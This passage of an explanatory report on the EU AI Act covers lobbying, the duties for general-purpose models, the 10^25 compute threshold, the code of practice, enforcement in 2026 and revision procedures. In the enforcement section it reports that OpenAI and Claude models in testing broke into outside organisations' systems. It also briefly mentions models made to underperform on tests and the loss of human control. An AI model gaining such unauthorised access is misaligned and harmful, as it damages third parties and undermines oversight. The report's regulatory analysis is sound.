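| Exempt providers that exclude high-risk uses and look for misuse | OpenAI, 2022 | Adapted: ruling out high-risk uses can keep a system out of the high-risk tier, but does not remove the duties for models |
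| Deal with realistic AI-generated content through transparency rules | OpenAI, 2022 | Adopted |
| Hold original developers responsible | AI Now brief, 2023 | Adapted: all have duties, but mostly to document and inform |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties for models | Italy, France and Germany, 2023 | Adapted: legal duties, with a code as one way to meet them |
| No separate tier for the strongest models | Italy, France and Germany, and Google, 2023 | Refused |
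| Model cards | Italy, France and Germany, 2023 | Adapted: longer documentation, mainly for authorities and other firms |
| No sanctions at first | Italy, France and Germany, 2023 | Adapted: fines are in the law, but start a year after the duties |
| No compulsory summary of training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Refused |
| No compulsory outside experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Adopted: providers may do their own testing |

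### Did lobbying change the text?

Companies had access to Members of Parliament and Commission officials. Members registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies or trade associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own, with Meta's preferred wording in the column for the final agreement. Microsoft circulated a revised position on the tiers on 13 October, four days before the press reported them.

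These facts show that the lobbyists worked hard and were well informed, but it is harder to establish that they influenced the text. The busiest month for meetings in Parliament was March 2023, when the rapporteurs proposed their rules for text generators, and Parliament later dropped the idea. Companies wanted it dropped, but so did Voss. On a simple reading, the proposal would also have made a recipe generator high-risk, so Parliament could have changed its mind without any lobbying.

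The removal of the outside experts is more suggestive of outside pressure. Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts from Parliament's article, and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Spain nevertheless proposed outside testers in October, but they were gone from the draft by 28 November and did not return. By then, however, three of the largest member states had rejected the top tier altogether, which may have mattered more than Microsoft's request.

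The evidence of influence on the text is strongest for the non-paper. In the November note, the Council of the EU said that the compromise took account of the governments' "most recent feedback", and several changes in the compromise match what the three governments had asked for. This is evidence of pressure from governments, but the case that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had persuaded those governments rests on personal ties, an anonymous source and plausible motives.

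Companies also lost on important points. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the summary of training material, but it stayed in every draft that autumn and in the law. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, while Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, so critics could have called almost any outcome a win for Big Tech. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the industry had "largely succeeded", but it published this before the last trilogue, in which the negotiators agreed on binding duties for models.

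### Was the 2021 draft too early?

This history could show that the Commission legislated too soon, since it based the law on intended purpose and the negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, with a different basis, within three years. It could also show that the procedure worked, because Parliament and the Council found the gap and fixed it before anyone had to obey the law.

GPT-3 had already been released by April 2021, which counts against the first reading. Information about general-purpose models was available to the Commission, but its drafters were not looking at them, so a short delay would not have helped. The question became urgent only when millions of people were using a product built on such a model, and waiting for that would also have delayed the rules on recruitment software.

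The drafts of 2021 and 2022 support the second reading, since the Council was working on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. But the repair also depended on luck. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2024, the Act would already have been in force for four months. It would probably have contained the Council's 2022 clause, which left the details to the Commission, and adding a chapter on models would have required an amendment.

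The criticism that the Act was rushed fits the end of 2023 better than the spring of 2021. In 2022 the Council wanted a consultation and a detailed impact assessment before the Commission decided how any requirements would apply to general-purpose AI. A year later the negotiators wrote the duties directly into the law, and in the last eight days before the final trilogue they changed the threshold for the strictest duties by a factor of ten.

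## What do the rules for general-purpose models require, and has the computing threshold kept up?

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act contain the rules for general-purpose models that the negotiators agreed in December 2023. Most providers mainly have to document their models and share information. Providers of the most capable models must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The Act identifies these models largely by a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

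### Duties for every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the main provision, lists four duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market:

- Keep technical documentation on how the model was built and tested, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
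- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

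The second duty is close to what six technology associations had asked for in November 2023. It gives a small company that makes a recruitment tool the right to some information about the model its product uses. However, none of the four duties requires a provider to make a model safer. A provider could fulfil them all with a model that gives bad medical advice, as long as it documented that honestly.

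Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption makes some sense, because other firms can examine an open model themselves. It doesn't apply to models classified as having systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

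A systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Commission's July 2026 enforcement announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over the AI.

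Providers of these models must also evaluate them, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

These duties leave a lot open. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, but few standardised protocols existed in 2024. The drafters avoided naming tests that would soon be out of date, so providers had little idea in advance how much testing would be enough.

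### How a model gets into the top tier

Article 51 gives two routes. The first applies if a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Providers and authorities are supposed to judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Digital industry groups had complained in 2023 that nobody could measure such capabilities. The drafters partly got around this problem by having the law presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

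The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company usually knows in advance that it will pass the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, which explain that training such a model takes considerable planning.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can contest the classification by showing that its model, "exceptionally" and because of specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines call for evidence about what the model can do. A model might, for instance, have turned out mediocre despite the enormous amount of computing used to train it. If the Commission is not convinced, the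 model stays in the top tier.

The second route is designation by the Commission, which can place a model in the top tier on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, however little computing the training took. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the law's criteria: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The law presumes a wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, the same number Spain had proposed for a separate tier in October 2023.

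A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The threshold therefore mostly determines who bears the burden of proof. Above 10²⁵ operations, the provider must show that its model is not dangerous enough for the top tier, while below that the Commission generally has to show that it is.

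### How to estimate training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

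The table applies the formula to four models. The first three are illustrative, and the fourth uses the figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Medium-sized, with twice the data | 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
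| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active, of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

A model's size can be a misleading guide to the computing used to train it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the full number into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is eighteen times too many and well above the threshold. The real figure is about a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with some of the best American models of its time.

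The formula also covers only the main training run, but the drafters wanted to count everything that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines therefore include an annex on how to calculate the total (copy published by PPC Land, 2025).

### The guidelines of July 2025

The guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They address whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act says such a model must have "significant generality", which a developer can't easily judge.

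The Commission again used training compute. Under its indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the number tenfold during the consultation, from the 10²² suggested in an earlier working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In 2023, the negotiators had cut the higher threshold by a factor of ten. These changes give reason to doubt that anyone derived the exact numbers from the risks.

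The lower figure is only an indicator, though, and the Commission can depart from it in either direction. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that a model for transcribing speech or sharpening images is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. A model below 10²³ can still be general-purpose if it does many different things well. An indicator is less likely than a strict limit to become obsolete, but it gives developers near the threshold less certainty.

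The guidelines also treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the large model in the table, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Almost no ordinary customer uses that much computing, so a start-up can adapt a model to read CVs without taking on a model developer's duties.

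The same rule is less reassuring for safety, because someone can train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally. Although the amount of computing is a reasonable measure of the work that went into a change, it is a poor measure of the danger.

### The code of practice

Providers also needed to know what kind of risk assessment the Commission would accept. Article 56 left this mainly to codes of practice. Independent experts submitted the first code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Act had called for the code by 2 May.

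The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the top tier. Signing is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard replaces the code, a provider can rely on it to show compliance with the law. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

About two dozen companies signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed, although journalists had linked France and Germany's resistance in 2023 to the two companies' interests. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said the rest of the code was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach.

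Meta refused to sign the code of practice, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta's head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The first reason is not very persuasive, because a company that stays outside the code has less certainty about what the Commission will accept. The second is more persuasive, because the code restores a softer version of the outside testing that the negotiators had dropped. Signatories generally have to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

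The code's drafters mostly avoided prescribing particular tests. A list of approved tests from July 2025 would probably have been of little use by the end of 2026. Instead, each signatory writes its own safety framework, which names the risks, describes how the signatory will measure them and sets the level of risk it will accept. Its evaluations must match the state of the art at the time, but it may use other methods if they are at least as safe. The drafters also asked signatories to consider how autonomously a model can act and what happens when people use it as an agent.

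The drawback of this flexibility is that companies set their own level of acceptable risk. The code is still stricter than the model cards proposed in 2023, because signatories must submit their frameworks and reports to the AI Office, which can ask questions. But the code has no numerical limit for an official to cite if they think a company has accepted too much risk.

### Is 10²⁵ too low or too high?

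If companies spend more on training, ordinary models will pass a fixed threshold for training compute, and their providers will have duties meant for a few leading companies. Dangerous models may also stay below the threshold if training becomes more efficient. Both spending and efficiency have been increasing since 2023.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. When the negotiators were setting the threshold, campaigners expected about ten providers in the top tier. One provider can have many models, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would have covered about 14 to 16 new models a year, a fairly steady number that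 a small office could keep up with.

The second problem, which is harder to see, is that training becomes about six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two.

For the three years from the political deal to December 2026, the same calculation gives 4.6 × 10²² operations, less than half of the Commission's indicator for being general-purpose at all. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, on 1.9 trillion tokens. This result is probably too low, because the sixfold figure is an average and some of the improvements behind it may help large models much more than small ones. But even if efficiency had only tripled each year, the figure would be 3.7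 × 10²³, one twenty-seventh of the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than computing to the recent growth in capabilities. By Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the best in the world, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

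The negotiators were probably right to cut the threshold from the November draft's 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in December 2023, because the higher figure would have left most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside the presumption. Kaplan's figures don't show that leading models have fallen below the actual threshold, since less than 10²⁶ can still be well above 10²⁵. But they do show that the threshold is a poor measure of capability. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, 5 × 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 achieve what would have taken about 10²⁸ three years earlier.

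The threshold counts only the computing used in training, but companies increasingly use computing afterwards too, for instance by letting a model reason at length before it answers. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it produce several answers and pick the best. Most of these improved test results more than training with five times the computing would have. If the same held for DeepSeek-V3, it would perform like a model trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold. The customer might add the tools, so the provider's count would never include them.

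### Which way should the threshold move?

Whether the threshold has kept up depends on what the top tier is for, which the drafters did not fully settle. They defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that only matches the best of 2023 no longer meets the definition. On this view, the threshold should rise as companies train larger models. The European Commission seemed to accept this in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which explains that the group of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation".

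Adaptation is plausible for some risks. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a 2023 model could find, a model of that strength is less of a threat to them. Adaptation is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a model that can give someone useful help with a pathogen is no safer once a better model exists. For that kind of risk, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

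The drafters gave the Commission reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Article 51 requires it to adjust the threshold when necessary for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, while better hardware lets companies afford more operations, so a single threshold can't track both changes.

The Commission has not changed the computing threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the 2026 amendment, still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and no public proposal to change the figure seems to have followed. The Commission may be cautious, since raising the threshold would release some companies from their duties and lowering it would bring in many small developers. It may also have nothing better to replace it with. Its research centre was already studying how to classify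 these models when the Commission first described its plans for the guidelines.

### Is designation a good enough backstop?

The best defence of the threshold is that it works as a first filter and doesn't have to measure danger. Training compute is known before a model exists, so the Commission can hear about a large model early, while benchmark results come only afterwards. It is also harder for a company to hide a training run that occupied thousands of chips for months than to make a model underperform on a test. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate it.

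Designation suits models that are small but unusually capable, and agents in particular. In its advice on agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. But three of the seven criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the training data and the computing used, and an efficient model may look unremarkable on all three. The Commission would then have to rely on tests and the number of users, but a newly released model has no users yet.

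The Commission also has to find the model first, because a provider below the threshold has to notify it only if the provider itself concludes that its model matches the most advanced ones. The AI Office and the Scientific Panel therefore have to watch a market in which developers release new models every week.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so for ten of those twelve months there were no experts to issue alerts. The panel now has 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists advice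 on classification among its main tasks.

The AI Office is not large either. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation on how it conducts evaluations and proceedings for fines followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

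The Commission wanted to begin enforcement gently. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

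On 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the top tier also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

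Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to journalists that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered how developers keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, a year after the duty to publish one began to apply. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second, stricter request and then fine it for not replying.

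Companies that build on a model can now also complain about its provider. A recruitment start-up that can't get the information it needs may use the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it may hesitate to report a company it depends on.

In October the two hacking incidents tested the law. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models.

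Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because its drafters excluded research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The drafters wanted to protect laboratories from product rules. This makes sense for most products, since a faulty lift doesn't endanger the public while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent with an internet connection can harm other organisations during a test.

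The Commission, too, has an argument for applying the rules before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and Article 52 can require them to notify the Commission before training is finished. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if the rules applied only after release. But Article 55 could also be read more narrowly, as requiring a provider to consider risks from development only once it puts the model on the market. On that reading, a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use and have no obligations to the AI Office for it, however far the model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

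## How can the Act be revised as AI changes?

The quicker ways of revising the AI Act can usually change less. For example, the Commission could publish guidelines on whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing, but a court could reject its view, and only Parliament and the Council can change the wording of the law. The table lists the options from the fastest in theory to the slowest.

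| Instrument | What it can change | Who decides | Time needed | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission's explanation of the Act | Commission | Months, in principle | The law itself |
| Codes of practice | Ways for model providers to show compliance | Experts draft them; the Commission assesses them | First code: 11 months after the Act's entry into force | Providers' legal duties |
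| Harmonised standards | Technical detail of the high-risk requirements | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | Years | The requirements and the systems they cover |
| Delegated acts | Parts of the law that the legislators named in advance | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Preparation, then up to six months | The bans, the eight areas of Annex III and most duties |
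| Ordinary legislation | Anything in the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Under 8 months for the 2026 amendment, almost 38 for the Act | Nothing, within the limits of the EU treaties |

Amending the Act has sometimes been faster than issuing guidelines, although legislation is usually the slowest instrument. Parliament and the Council signed the 2026 amendment less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The Commission expects to finish its guidelines on high-risk systems at the end of 2026, 29 months after the Act entered into force.

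### Guidelines, codes and standards

Guidelines can matter a lot even though they are not binding. When the Commission wrote in its draft guidelines that a chatbot sold as suitable for almost anything may count as high-risk, it extended the practical reach of the rules without changing their text. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission has had to involve the AI Board, which represents the national governments, when it writes guidelines.

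A code of practice is also fairly easy to revise, since experts can redraft it and companies can sign the new version. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, giving it validity throughout the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that step on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, which makes it simpler to replace a code that has fallen behind the technology.

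Standards take longer because committees of engineers have to agree on them. If the committees fail to produce them, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. Neither standards nor specifications can add a requirement that the legislators left out.

### What the Commission can change by delegated act

A delegated act changes the text of the law. Parliament and the Council can't amend a delegated act, but either can block it by objecting within three to six months. Under the EU treaties, they may delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, so they must make the basic choices themselves.

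*Article 7*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for revising the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission can add a use, or change an existing one, if the systems are intended for one of the eight areas already in the annex and their risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use if the systems no longer pose a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

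The second condition for removal is hard to meet. Taking recruitment software off the list, for example, would almost always lower protection, unless another EU law required much the same safeguards. The list is therefore easier to lengthen than to shorten, and Article 7 offers little help to a company that thinks the rules are too strict for its product.

Such a company might do better with the exemption for minor tasks. Under Article 6(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Commission may add to or change the four exemption conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may lower the overall level of protection. Cabral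 points out that the Commission could in theory widen the exemption enough to effectively remove a use from the list, but thinks this would probably break the requirement to keep the exemption consistent with the list.

The Commission's power under Article 6 covers only the four conditions for exemption, so it cannot change the rule that systems which profile people are always high-risk. A delegated act under that article could not exempt a program that ranks job applicants by their personal data, even if the program proved safe.

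For general-purpose models, Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators, and Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. The Commission can use these powers to change which models are in this top tier, but the duties for those models are set in the articles themselves. It could not, for example, require outside audits of them by delegated act.

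Providers now assess most systems listed in Annex III themselves, including recruitment software, but Article 43(6) lets the Commission require checks by independent bodies. For a company, that might matter more than a new entry on the list.

### How long the powers last, and what changed in 2026

Article 97 gives the Commission these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of them nine months before the end of the period, so by the start of November 2028.

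The 2026 amendment left Articles 7, 51 and 112 (on reviews) unchanged but gave the Commission two new powers. The Commission can now update the technology codes for testing bodies. More importantly, it can limit the AI Act's requirements for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts where EU product law has matching requirements that give equal or better protection. It must adopt delegated acts on this by 2 August 2027. These acts can relieve companies of duplicate duties, but the amendment gave the Commission no power to ban more practices or to add a ninth area to Annex III.

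The amendment may also have accidentally delayed the Commission's existing power to change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Article 7, which grants that power, is in the part of the Act that the legislators postponed, so artificialintelligenceact.eu dates it from 2 December 2027. Read literally, this means that the Commission cannot yet change the list, although its five-year mandate to do so has been running since 2024. That would leave only 20 months of the first mandate. The legislators' reasons for the delay, such as late standards, have little to do with who may update the list. The Commission may read the dates differently, since it has written that monitoring and revision apply even before the high-risk rules do.

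The Commission does not seem to have adopted any delegated act under the AI Act. The computing threshold is unchanged, and the Commission proposed no change to Annex III in its first yearly review.

### Is the procedure flexible enough?

Cabral's main criticism is that the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas. ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by a centre for non-profit law, had warned the drafters of this limit while the Act was still a draft, and proposed letting the Commission add areas by delegated act.

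The treaties partly justify the limit, because adding a ninth area could bring a whole industry under the Act, and that would be hard to call a change to a non-essential element. There is also a democratic case for leaving such a decision to elected politicians, who would have to defend it, but this doesn't narrow the gap.

The limit matters less if the Commission reads the areas broadly. It thinks debt-collection software could fall under essential services or the administration of justice, although neither heading mentions debt. Most chatbots that offer emotional support fit none of the listed uses, and it is not obvious which of the eight areas would cover one that someone downloads for personal use.

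The rule that a new use must match the risk of those already listed keeps the Commission from adding every use that raises concern, but it also makes new decisions depend on earlier ones. In its first review, for example, the Commission considered cameras that detect traffic offences. It decided that they belonged to law enforcement but were less intrusive than the uses listed there, because a traffic fine has milder consequences than a criminal charge. That seems reasonable for a single camera, but the comparison would be harder for a use that does slight harm to millions of people.

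If the Commission can't make a change itself, the EU has to use ordinary legislation, which Cabral thinks may be too slow. He cites a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval. He also warns that a proposal to change one annex could reopen the whole AI Act to negotiation, leaving companies unsure about all its rules. Legislators could reduce that risk by attaching the change to another law on a related subject.

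The 2026 amendment supports part of this. It was quicker than Cabral's example but far from narrow, changing dozens of provisions, including those on deadlines, fines and the powers of the AI Office.

### The scheduled reviews

The drafters did not rely on the Commission to notice problems by itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, it has to carry out several reviews:

- Every year, it checks whether the uses in Annex III or the list of banned practices need to change.
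- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether to extend the areas of Annex III or add new ones, and on the transparency rules and supervision. It must also evaluate the AI Office by that date.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it evaluates the Act as a whole and proposes amendments where appropriate.
- By 2 August 2031, it assesses how authorities have enforced the Act.

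These duties only require the Commission to review and report, and it can conclude that nothing needs to change. The yearly checks also end if Parliament or the Council lets the delegated powers expire.

The Act schedules no separate review of the computing threshold, which negotiators set at 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must update it "when necessary", but the first scheduled report that must cover the model chapter is due in 2029, more than five years after the negotiators chose that figure.

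The legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 without moving the review dates. The Commission's report on the areas listed in Annex III is still due in August 2028. By then the Commission will have eight months' experience of the Annex III rules, instead of the two years it would have had under the original timetable. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products start to apply on the day the report is due, though the report is mainly meant to review the Annex III areas.

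### What the first yearly check found

The first check was due in August 2025, but the Commission missed the deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It sent Parliament and the Council its findings on 20 May 2026, in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission said the next check was also due in 2026, but it does not seem to have published a second report by early December.

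The Commission had asked the member states for their views in May and June 2025. Most of those present at the meetings saw no need to change the bans, and many saw no need to change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. They generally thought it "premature" to amend the list because the rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. Like the companies that had once argued that people knew too little about AI to write the rules, these governments gave a lack of knowledge as a reason to leave the law as it was.

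The governments had a fair point about the bans, which had applied for only a few months and could not yet be enforced by any authority. But waiting for experience with Annex III could take a long time, because the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. The next yearly checks will probably run into the same problem. The Commission also hoped to learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under a regulator's supervision, but the 2026 amendment gave member states an extra year to set them up.

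A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Just over 10% of respondents proposed additional bans, and around 20% suggested changes to Annex III. The Commission reported that a substantial number considered the existing lists adequate, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so the figures don't show how many supported the lists.

The most useful evidence came from an OECD database of AI incidents. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half had nothing to do with the Act or were already covered by other EU laws, such as copyright law. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, deserved a closer look. Two-thirds of those concerned practices that were already banned or might need banning, and the rest fell within the areas listed in Annex III.

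The database relies mostly on media reports, which the Commission acknowledged is a weakness. Journalists are likely to write about a fake video of a politician but much less likely to hear about an applicant whom a program wrongly rejected, particularly if the applicant never found out.

The Commission found many incidents that belonged to one of the eight areas without clearly matching a listed use. Most of the examples it gave were political disinformation campaigns. It also decided to monitor software that screens tenants, sets the price of car or home insurance, or acts as a companion, but proposed no additions to the list. In each case it first wanted more evidence of harm or a chance to see how well the existing rules worked.

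It did find one probable gap in the bans: AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### A ban that needed a new law

The 2024 list banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities and thereby causes significant harm. The Commission concluded that these bans did not cover apps that undress people in photographs. The apps harm their victims without manipulating them into doing anything, and a victim may never have used or even heard of the app.

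A delegated act could not have closed the gap, because such acts can amend the annexes but not the list of prohibited practices (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Adding the apps to Annex III would have made little sense even if they had fitted one of its areas. High-risk systems are legal if their providers meet the requirements, so an app designed for abuse would have remained legal as long as its maker met requirements such as documentation.

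That left ordinary legislation. The Commission had proposed the 2026 amendment to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk rules, and its proposal did not include the ban. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included a similar one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Some of the other dates in the table come from the law firm Cooley and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

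| Step | Date | Months since the consultation opened |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's consultation opens; several respondents raise nude deepfakes | 6 June 2025 | 0 |
| Commission misses the deadline for its first yearly check | August 2025 | 2 |
| Commission proposes the amendment, without a ban | 19 November 2025 | 5 |
| Council and Parliament each add a ban | March 2026 | 9 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 7 May 2026 | 11 |
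| Commission's yearly check reports a possible gap | 20 May 2026 | 11 |
| Parliament and Council sign the amendment | 8 July 2026 | 13 |
| Amendment enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 14 |
| Ban starts to apply | 2 December 2026 | 18 |

The count starts with the consultation because public alarm has no exact starting date. It could reasonably start in January 2024, since the Commission found such images among incidents reported from then onwards. By that count, the EU took almost three years.

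The legislators took only about four months to get from their March positions to the signature, and providers of these systems then had less than five months to comply. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

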